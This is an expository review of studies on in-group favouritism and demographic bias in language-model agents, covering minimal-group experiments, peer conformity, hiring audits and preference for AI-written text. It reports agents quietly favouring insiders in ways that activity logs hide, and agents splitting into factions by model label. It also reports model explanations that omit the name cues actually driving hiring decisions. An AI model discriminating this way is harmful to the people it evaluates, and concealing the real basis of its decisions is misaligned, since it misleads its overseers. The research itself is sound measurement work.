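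When one recipient came from each group, the shift from this baseline towards the agent's own group was statistically significant in three versions of the table, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. When the researchers described the other group as human, the shift was not significant in any of the three.

Wang and colleagues suggest that when an agent believes its counterpart is human, a learned norm about treating people fairly overrides its habit of favouring its own side. The favouritism can return when the agent is unsure whether its counterpart is human.

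Language models also favor an in-group when they only complete sentences and have nothing to allocate. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are" and "They are". The models expressed solidarity with "us" and hostility to "them" in patterns similar to people's. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* adds that models tuned with human feedback showed less hostility, while further training on partisan text made models about five times as hostile to outsiders. This supports the idea that the bias comes from text and that later training can change it. But a model could write warmly about "us" and still divide points evenly.

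### Twenty agents and two invented names

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, followed agents through repeated meetings. Twenty copies of one model interacted for 500 turns. In each turn, one agent met another at random and chose one of six actions. Each action changed the agent's trust in its partner, a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5:

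| Action | Change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperate | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 |
| Acknowledge neutrally | 0 |
| Gossip | −0.05 |
| Criticise | −0.15 |

Half of the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. The general instructions didn't mention groups or competition. Each agent saw its current trust scores, a summary of past events and a short description of its own personality, such as "diplomatic and fair".

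Lee compared three conditions. In the hidden-label condition, each agent saw only its own label, as an internal tag. In the visible-label condition, it also saw the labels of all the other agents, including its partner. The scarcity condition kept the labels visible but limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its own turns. Lee tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each condition 20 times per model, for a total of 360 simulations.

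The next table gives the final trust gap, which is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group. The last column gives the average difference in trust change per turn between meetings with insiders and outsiders.

| Model | Trust gap, labels hidden | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, scarcity | Per-turn gap, labels visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
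| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Llama | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.011 |

All six models favoured their own group when they could see the labels, and none did when the labels were hidden. An agent that can't see its partner's label has no basis for discriminating, so the hidden-label result is weak evidence about the models themselves. It does show that the simulation produces no gap without visible labels, so the labels must have caused the gaps in the next column.

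In another condition, Lee removed the labels from the list of trust scores, so that each agent saw only its own label and its current partner's. This cut the number of visible labels from 21 to two, but between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model.

Bias was lower on average under scarcity in all six models, and OLMo's disappeared. Lee had expected it to hold steady or rise, based on research on human groups competing for resources. The experiment may have imitated scarcity poorly, because it limited cooperation and alliances but not compliments. Llama, for instance, cooperated in only about one turn in a thousand under scarcity, so there was little cooperation to limit.

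### Friendly actions that go to insiders

Visible labels didn't make the agents more hostile. Gossip and criticism each made up no more than 0.1% of actions towards either group under scarcity, and neither became more common in any model when Lee revealed the labels. The agents discriminated by being friendly to insiders and merely neutral to outsiders. These are the shares of meetings under scarcity in which each model chose the neutral action:

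| Model | Neutral to insiders | Neutral to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 38.8% | 55.1% |
| Falcon | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemma | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral | 5.5% | 11.6% |
| Llama | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| OLMo | 76.8% | 77.2% |

The differences were generally larger without scarcity. Qwen3's was about 30 percentage points, compared with 16 here.

In an example from Lee, a Kappa agent running on Qwen3 met a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent on consecutive turns. Its trust score for both was 0.50, but it greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the other Kappa agent. Neither message would look objectionable in a log. The agent discriminated by withholding a compliment, much as the white householders in Greenwald and Pettigrew's example did by passing on fewer messages for Black callers.

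Counting how often an agent takes each action can completely hide this bias, because the totals don't show who receives each action. Llama complimented its partners in about 85% of meetings whether or not labels were visible, and no action's share changed by more than 0.6 percentage points between the two conditions. But when labels were visible, it complimented insiders 11.9 points more often than outsiders. That works out to roughly 91% of meetings with insiders and 79% with outsiders, which still averages 85%.

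The totals did change in other models. Qwen3 moved about ten percentage points of its actions from compliments to cooperation, and Falcon moved about nine from compliments to neutral acknowledgements. Someone reading the log would notice the change, but an agent that became more reserved towards everybody could produce the same totals as one that became more reserved towards outsiders.

### What the trust rules added

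The models chose the actions, and Lee's rules turned them into trust. With labels visible, Qwen3 complimented insiders 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with them 15.8 points more often. Multiplying each difference by the trust that the action earns gives the per-turn gap:

0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20 = 0.054

This gap is the better guide to the model's behaviour, although Lee chose the weights 0.15 and 0.20. The rules then enlarge it, because a friendly action raises trust on both sides even though only one agent chose it, and because the effects add up over time. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so over 500 turns each pair meets 2.6 times on average. Multiplying the per-turn gap by 2.6 gives a final gap of 0.14 for Qwen3 and 0.05 for Llama, compared with the 0.10 and 0.033 that Lee measured. The measured gaps are probably smaller because trust can't rise above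 1, so some friendly actions towards trusted insiders have no effect.

Lee's own conversion rate, 0.012 of trust for each percentage point of difference in compliments, is less accurate. It would give Llama a trust gap of 0.14, over four times the measured gap.

The gap was still growing after 500 turns. Simple addition of small differences is enough to explain its size, though Lee describes them as compounding and expects longer runs to widen the gap. Under these rules, a very long run should eventually close the gap if the agents keep behaving the same way, because they almost never do anything that lowers trust and nearly every score would end up at 1. A real system might behave quite differently if agents could choose their partners, whereas Lee's met at random. They might stop meeting outsiders altogether, as Bai and colleagues' choosers did with groups they had written off early. Even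 with random meetings, two of the six models, Qwen3 and Falcon, formed networks in which high trust clustered within groups.

### Whose answers agents accept

An agent may also rely on labels when it decides whom to believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models personas that described the ages, jobs and interests of invented people. An agent first answered a question alone, then heard two peers argue for different wrong answers. One peer had a persona similar to the agent's, and the other had a dissimilar one. The researchers counted only cases in which the agent's first answer was right.

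The agents switched to the similar peer's wrong answer much more often than to the dissimilar peer's, and the preference grew as the difference in similarity between the two peers increased. It nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the personas and left the arguments unchanged. In another version, one of the two peers was right, and the agents' accuracy improved much more when it was the similar one. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers. Lei and colleagues tried three prompts to reduce the preference, and an instruction to judge arguments only on their merits worked best.

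A persona carries more information than a label like Kappa or Tilon, which makes the result harder to interpret. An agent playing an engineer may have some reason to trust another engineer on a technical question. It may also prefer similar people because it has concluded that its character would.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, avoided these problems by including arbitrary colours among their labels. They showed 12 models questions from nine tests, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. The table shows how often the models switched from their own answer to the majority's. Without labels, they did so 13.3% of the time.

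| How the groups differ | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary colour | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Here the label mainly made models discount outsiders. This improved their accuracy because the majority was always wrong. But an agent that discounts outsiders because of a colour will also discount them when they are right. The effects are smaller than in the human study on which Soffer and colleagues based their experiment, where conformity rose from 32% to 58% with an in-group majority and fell to 8% with an out-group majority.

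Adding an eighth peer with the correct answer could make the models more likely to follow the wrong majority. When the majority shared the model's label and the correct peer didn't, the models followed the majority 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. A developer who adds an agent from another company to catch a group's mistakes can't assume that the group will accept its corrections.

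The models did not significantly discount human majorities, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that favouritism weakens towards people. But they followed AI majorities more than unlabelled ones, so people were still at a relative disadvantage. However, the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models judging texts generally trust human authors more than other AIs.

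Soffer and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering. This cut conformity to unlabelled majorities to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group membership, although a small effect remained for arbitrary colours. Reasoning can help here because the questions have correct answers that the model can work out, unlike a decision about how to divide points.

### Labels that name the model

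Companies increasingly combine models from different developers, and an agent's name or message header may reveal which model it runs on. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) tests whether this information divides a group trying to cooperate.

Groups of nine to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, played two games. In one, they had to elect a leader with three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they had to vote out members, by a two-thirds majority each time, until only a few remained. In every round, each agent cast a vote and sent it, with a message, to two others. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained anything from helping its own model family.

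The researchers then clustered the agents by whose votes they adopted in the next round and checked whether the clusters matched the model families. Their measure is near 0 when clusters and families are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. Without labels, it never exceeded 0.08. With correct labels, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. All 24 settings with family labels met their criterion for factions, and none of the 12 without labels did.

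Models from one family might agree because they reason similarly or recognise one another's style. To test this, Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might be told it was a Gemma model. The factions followed the false labels much more closely than the real families. Factions also formed when the labels were colours, such as teal and coral, so the developers' reputations can't fully explain them.

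An agent can behave this way without loyalty, because a vote with no correct answer gives it little to base its choice on, and a visible label is an easy way to decide whom to support or remove. But if the labels were a way to coordinate, they worked badly. Across the two games, labelled groups used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) and succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 96% for unlabelled groups. When the elected leader had to answer a difficult science question for the group, labelled groups of nine also answered correctly 9% less often, in relative terms, than unlabelled ones.

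Unlike the bargaining custom between purple and teal players, this division hurts performance, so a company that monitored speed and success would at least notice that something was wrong. Withholding the labels from the agents prevented the factions, and the software that assigns the work could still record which model is which.

### When favouritism has a price

The boys in Tajfel's experiments couldn't keep the money they handed out, and the agents in most label experiments have nothing to lose either. Lee's *Toward a social psychology of AI* (September 2026) returned to this kind of one-off choice to study minimal-group bias in language-model agents. Chen (2026) points out in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that the deciding agent lost nothing by giving in that study, or in any other minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find.

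Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Anthropic models in societies that usually had eight agents and two arbitrary groups. In the free version, an agent divided ten points between a member of its own group (an insider) and a member of another group (an outsider). In the costly version, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, so it ranges from −10 to 10. Some agents knew only the group labels when they decided, while others first played ten rounds together or read a history Chen had written.

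| Model | Label only, free | Label only, costly | After seeing groups favour themselves | After seeing own group favour the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 8.23 | −8.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 7.21 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
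| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

The last two columns come from the costly version with written histories. The agents saw the labels in the history but not beside the candidates, whom they could recognise by name.

A bare label had a large effect on most models when they only divided points between others, and a much smaller one when they could keep points for themselves. Chen concludes that the large effect is mostly a product of the first task. But part of the drop is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps more points has fewer left to divide unequally. When Chen tested different wordings on GPT-4.1 mini, the agent kept about four points when it could and gave the insider about 2.6 more than the outsider. The insider therefore got about 4.3 of the six points given away, or 72%. When the agent couldn't keep points, the difference was 6.23, so the insider got about 8.1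 of the ten points, or 81%. Letting the agent keep points more than halved the difference but reduced the insider's share only modestly.

Lee's simulation resembles Chen's free version, since an agent gives up nothing by paying a compliment. This could be another reason bias was no higher when Lee rationed cooperation, although limiting friendly actions isn't quite the same as making agents give something up for them.

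When giving left the giver with less, past behaviour mattered more than the label. After ten rounds together, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured insiders by about 3.5 to 8 points more than they did from the label alone. The effect extended to strangers who carried a familiar label but had never played. Guo and Xu couldn't test this step from individual reputation to group discrimination. The effect was also stronger among members of a minority, at 5.8 points for a group of three compared with 4.3 for the group of nine it played with.

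Chen describes the agents' behaviour as conformity to what they observed in the written histories. When everyone in the history had divided points evenly, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, the agent did the same. The label still matters because the agent uses it to judge which group's behaviour to expect from a stranger, and because a small initial preference can become the custom that agents copy in later rounds.

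An individual's record could override the group's. Chen wrote a history in which each group favoured its own members, but one insider had been mean to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the OpenAI models then gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still preferred the insider. Better models in this test made better use of information about individuals. The rowing agents with memory also used such information, but to a lesser extent.

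Agents that had seen each group favour its own members often kept favouring their own group after Chen hid the labels, because they remembered who belonged to which group. In 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, favouritism fell to about zero only when Chen also gave the candidates new names. Removing labels from a running system may therefore achieve little if its agents have memories.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the clearest null results. When agents running on Astra played together, they divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and neither Claude model showed any label effect when giving was free. Greater capability alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were among the most biased models when giving was free. Training may explain it, but Chen's experiments don't identify which part of training is responsible.

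These models can still learn favouritism from others. Astra favoured its own group by 5.0 points after reading a history of other agents favouring theirs, but by only 0.2 after seeing only its own record of favouritism. A test of Astra by itself would find no bias, yet Astra might become biased among agents that already are, much as Köster and colleagues' unbiased newcomer did. Opus 5.5 hardly copied favouritism towards its own group, though it would copy generosity towards the other group.

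Each of Chen's tests used only four to eight societies per model, and none included the most capable Claude model. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. The effect persisted under every wording in the nine strongest OpenAI models that responded to history.

### Acting out a familiar experiment

Tajfel's experiments appear in many textbooks, so a model given a similar set-up may reproduce their results from its training data without having any general tendency to favour its own group.

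Telling a model which experiment it is in can change its behavior. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave three models a classic conformity experiment, in which several people give the same wrong answer about the length of a line and the participant has to decide whether to agree. One model, gpt-oss-120B, never followed the majority when the prompt presented the task as routine. When the prompt named the experiment, it followed the majority in 83% of cases, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Naming the experiment had little effect on the other two models.

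Bose also ran the minimal group experiment on gpt-oss-120B, with either Klee and Kandinsky groups or nonsense groups assigned by a coin toss. When the prompt named the experiment, the model gave its own group between 21% and 25% more of the total with the Klee and Kandinsky groups and about 14% more with the nonsense groups, compared with about 35% for people. The model's figures exclude runs in which Bose described it as sceptical and independent-minded, which showed less favouritism. The smaller effect with nonsense groups would be expected if the model was partly reproducing a known result. But Bose reports favouritism figures only for runs that named the experiment, so the results can't show whether naming it made a difference.

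Without a persona, the model also refused to make between 10% and 24% of the allocations, so the measured favouritism covers only the rest. Refusing may be a sensible response to being asked to divide resources by group, and leaving refusals out could make a model look more biased than it is.

Lee tried to answer the objection by telling the agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could help. If the agents were merely following a hint, a stronger hint should have increased the bias, but it reduced the bias in four of the six models. However, three of those four models complimented almost everybody, which left little room for favouritism to show. The reasons the agents gave under the original prompt also suggest that some of them assumed things about the groups that the prompt had not stated. One Qwen3 agent explained its neutral reply to an outsider with "we are from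 rival groups", although its instructions had not mentioned a rivalry.

Chen's written histories provide better evidence. An agent reciting Tajfel's result would favour its own group whatever history it was given, but all 18 models favoured the other group when the history showed their own group doing so. This rules out the simplest objection, that the models were only reciting Tajfel's result. They may still have been continuing the pattern in the histories, since language models are good at continuing any pattern in the text before them.

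Whether the agent dividing the points was biased or playing a part makes no difference to the agent that receives fewer, but it matters for predicting where the bias will appear. If models only acted out known experiments, ordinary work would seldom trigger the bias. But Del Giudice and colleagues' agents divided along the labels in votes that look little like Tajfel's experiments. When Chen wrote "team" instead of "group" in the free version, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave the insider everything, and a company might well use the word "team" when it organises its agents.

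## Matched tests of agents' decisions

Experiments with invented labels can show that an agent favours one group over another, but an employer also needs to know how its agent treats real groups. Researchers usually find out with a matched test, in which they give the agent cases that are identical except for one group cue, such as a name, and compare its decisions. Any difference beyond chance must come from the cue.

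The method comes from studies of human employers. In a field experiment published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés, some with names like Emily and Greg and others with names like Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés with white-sounding names got more replies. The test is easier to run on language models because an employer would soon notice the same résumé under six names, but a model can't compare versions it gets in separate conversations.

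A matched test detects only the unequal treatment caused by the cue it varies, such as a name. A rule against gaps in employment rejects the same résumé under a man's name and under a woman's, so the test won't reveal that the rule excludes more mothers. Matched tests are therefore better suited to finding direct discrimination than indirect discrimination, which they detect poorly. They also miss the effects of cues that the researcher didn't vary. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer gender from other signals in an anonymous résumé, such as its wording. A test that changes only the name won't detect discrimination based on that wording.

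### What a name conveys

Readers also infer more than race and gender from a name. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names from their matched test, with no résumé attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender 97% of the time. They rated Black-sounding names as lower in social status in 56% of cases, but never did so for white-sounding names. They also found Black-sounding names less familiar than the others, and assumed that people with Hispanic-sounding names were foreign-born in 95% of cases.

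If a model rates someone named Jamal lower, it may be reacting to perceived race, presumed poverty or an unfamiliar name. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need names that differ in perceived race but match in perceived status and familiarity.

### Six names and three kinds of decision

AgentFairBench contains 48 invented profiles of 40 to 75 words: 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 emergency patients. The model receives each profile under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). It decides whether to interview the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the patient for urgent care. It also scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and uses five-point scales for interest rates and medical urgency.

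Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku and Llama did all three tasks, while the reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Three versions told the model to decide directly, to reason step by step first, or to imagine an advocate and a sceptic debating the case. A fourth let it ask for one more piece of information. A fifth only made the direct instruction longer, to check whether length alone had any effect.

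Each decision was a single call to the model. The advocate and the sceptic existed only within one response, and a model that asked for more information got none and had to decide anyway. No agent kept a memory, used a tool or received another agent's opinion. AgentFairBench therefore measures how a name affects one decision, and it can't detect bias that builds up while an agent works. Morla and colleagues expected disparities to grow as the instructions became more agent-like. They found no such trend, but because the test didn't include working agents, it is weak evidence about whether the trend exists.

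### Telling a disparity from noise

Language models often give different answers to the same question. Haiku gave a repeated case the same score only 35% of the time. One applicant's scores under six names will therefore differ somewhat even if the names have no effect. To recognise a real disparity, a researcher needs to know the noise floor, which is how much scores differ when the same case is run again.

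In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues measured the noise floor as the difference between two runs and compared it with the difference between the highest and lowest of the six scores. The second difference was about 2.4 times the first, which they read as substantial disparity. They later realised that the range of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two, even if the names have no effect.

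The reason is easy to see for a single point x on the scale. The spread of k scores covers x unless all k of them fall on the same side of it. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls at or below x, the chance that the spread covers x is

1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ.

Adding this up over the whole scale gives the average spread. It grows with k, because the more scores there are, the less likely they are to fall on one side. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the averages are:

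| Number of scores | Average spread, in standard deviations of noise | Compared with two scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of three points, two runs of the same application will differ by 3.4 points on average, and the highest and lowest of six runs will differ by 7.6. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 2.25, even when the names have no effect. Nearly all of the 2.4 in the draft was therefore an artefact of comparing a range across six runs with a difference between two.

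Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model accepts a borderline applicant 10% of the time at random, two runs disagree 18% of the time. Six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time, 2.6 times as often. An auditor could therefore report that "the decision changed with the name for nearly half of applicants" even if the name had no effect.

The spread across six scores should be compared with the spread that noise alone would produce across six scores, which Morla and colleagues estimated from repeated runs. Of 40 combinations of model, task and instruction, 32 had exceeded the noise floor based on two runs, but only ten exceeded the new one. The researchers attributed these ten to nearly deterministic answers, which leave hardly any noise to divide the spread by.

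The new floor may be a little too high. If names had no effect, the ratio of spread to floor should be around one, but it was reliably below one in 11 of the 34 combinations in the main analysis. A floor that is too high could hide a small disparity, so it helps that the researchers also used a test that doesn't depend on the floor.

### A small difference in hiring

A group can score slightly lower across many cases without widening the spread of scores in any one case. If noise moves each score by several points, a consistent two-point penalty will be hard to see for a single applicant. Averaging a group's scores over 24 applicants and two runs reduces the noise about sevenfold, which may make the penalty visible.

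Morla and colleagues therefore averaged each group's scores and measured the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They then shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a gap at least as large. If names don't matter, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle and should seldom produce an unusually large gap.

After a correction for running many tests, 4 of the 34 combinations showed a group effect. All four were in hiring: Sonnet and Llama deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable imagining the debate. The effects were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 of a noise standard deviation. The highest- and lowest-scoring groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on the 100-point scale, and applicants with white men's names scored lowest in all four.

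When Sonnet decided directly, it interviewed 50% of the applicants with white men's names (24 of 48 decisions) and 65% of those with Black women's names (31 of 48). The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold. However, the gap is only seven interviews, and none of the other 33 combinations fell below the threshold.

The researchers describe their contribution as an instrument and a correction, and warn against reading the result as a general finding about agents. Three of the four models come from one company, and each group has only five names. The shuffling test can show that the groups differ, but not which group differs from the others. In two further combinations, both with Haiku, the result just missed significance. White men scored lowest in one, and Black men scored lowest in the other, which had the largest gap in the study.

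White men's names also came last in both halves of the hiring profiles, one of which the researchers had added later. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.028, or one in 36, which is correct if the group was named in advance. If it wasn't, the relevant probability is that of any one group coming last in both halves, which is one in six, and the result is much weaker evidence.

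The names may even have revealed that this was a test. Many of them, including Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal, come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, and a model trained on text about it could recognise them and favour the Black-sounding names. The study wasn't designed to check whether this happened.

Morla and colleagues found no group effect in lending or triage. Haiku approved 94% of borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% and still showed no effect, so the lending result is reasonable evidence against a large disparity. The triage result is weaker evidence because a clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that a yes-or-no decision didn't suit triage, which sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away.

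Detecting smaller effects takes more data. The researchers estimate that the hiring test would detect a penalty of 0.8 noise standard deviations against one group 98% of the time, but a penalty of 0.5 only 66% of the time. They recommend using 36 profiles with three runs each.

### Larger tests and more realistic ones

A test with enough résumés doesn't need matched copies. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, collected 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs and recombined their contents into about 361,000 invented ones. They gave each invented résumé a randomly chosen name that signalled one of four groups: Black women, white women, Black men or white men. With about 90,000 résumés in each group, differences in quality average out, and even a gap of one percentage point in selection rates would stand out clearly from chance.

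An and colleagues report in their VoxDev article, *AI in hiring*, that the models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe these biases as mild, at 1% to 2%. A test with 24 profiles would usually miss a gap of this size, yet it could affect many people if much of an industry used the same model.

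Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions against bias still work when the task looks more like real hiring. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate had reduced racial and gender gaps to almost nothing. When the researchers kept these instructions but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. The 12% gap is the largest from many combinations of models and prompts, so the typical gap was smaller. But chance wouldn't explain why the direction was the same each time.

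Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Adding details about Meta produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in decisions by GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

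The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one condition, changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting the names wouldn't have removed the bias, because models also favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those with a similar link to Georgetown or Emory.

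As an alternative to prompts, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representations. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these over texts about people from one group and over texts about people from another. The difference between the two averages gives a direction u along which the model represents, say, race. They then replaced each activation v with

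v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 4 and 2 along the direction, b is 3, and the edit moves every applicant's position to 3 without changing the rest of the activation. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a model over the internet generally can't use it.

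### Why the direction varies

Models that pass direct tests for bias can still assign people to stereotyped roles. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 questions from the BBQ stereotype test that didn't give enough information to answer. In 98% of cases, it correctly said it didn't know. But the researchers also asked it to attach "white" or "black" to each word in a list. In the example they describe, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black".

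They then asked eight models to make relative decisions, such as which of two people should lead each of two workshops. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the workshop on management and Julia the one on weddings. It also recommended white candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones. Across the models, decisions were biased on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The test wasn't strictly matched, because in the hiring and workshop examples GPT-4 first wrote the candidates' profiles and may have made them different.

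The results of these studies point in different directions:

| Study | Decision | Who did worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An and colleagues | Assess one résumé | Black men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview one candidate or not | White and male candidates |
| Morla and colleagues | Score one short profile | White men, slightly |
| Bai, Wang and colleagues | Match two people to two roles | Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab candidates |

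The kind of decision explains part of this. When a model assesses one applicant at a time, it can accept everyone who is good enough, so a slight preference may never change the outcome. But if it must match two similar people to two jobs, it has to separate them somehow, and even a weak association may determine who gets which job. Fairness training may also apply more readily to an obvious hiring question, such as whether to interview someone, than to a question about workshops.

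Bias also depends on the type of model. The study of alignment and hiring found that training on human preferences can create a bias in favor of female and Black candidates. In contrast, Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports discrimination, especially against Black men, in a simulation that used language models for retrieval (searching a collection of résumés for the ones that best fit a job).

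But even audits of the same model can conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of one version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. The names, résumés and wording an auditor chooses can evidently change the result. An employer therefore can't infer from a published test of the same model which group its agent disfavours, and has to test the agent with its own prompts and job descriptions.

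### Changing the author instead of the name

Researchers have used similar tests to see whether models prefer text that a model wrote. Unlike the experiments that labelled messages with a model's family, these tests usually don't name the author, so any preference has to come from the text.

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose whichever comes first. Thirteen research assistants were given similar choices, six for each type of item, without knowing who had written what.

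| Item | Author of the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues count a model's preference for AI text as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's preference. By this measure, the evidence is strong for products and much weaker for films. With only six people per type of item, a 12-point gap could easily result from which people took part.

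### Résumés and cover letters

The preference for AI text can be very strong in hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models became common. They had models write a new opening summary for each one without changing the facts. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. Self-preference is the chance that a model chooses its own summary minus the chance that it chooses the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own about 91% of the time.

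"Self-preference" may be a misleading name, because models didn't consistently favour their own text over another model's. DeepSeek-V3 did, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. Most of the effect may therefore be a preference for the way language models write in general.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the evaluating model, and the model chose four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. A real employer would rarely see two versions of the same résumé, so the advantage in practice could be smaller.

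Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered its self-preference from 82% to 61%. A majority vote with two much smaller models lowered it to 30%, but most of that drop would occur even if the smaller models voted at random. Random votes would cut the figure to 41%, and they would weaken GPT-4o's good judgements as much as its bias.

When every applicant uses AI, the differences are much smaller. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs. Nine of the models then scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the writing models' average advantage ranged from +0.45 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to −0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12.

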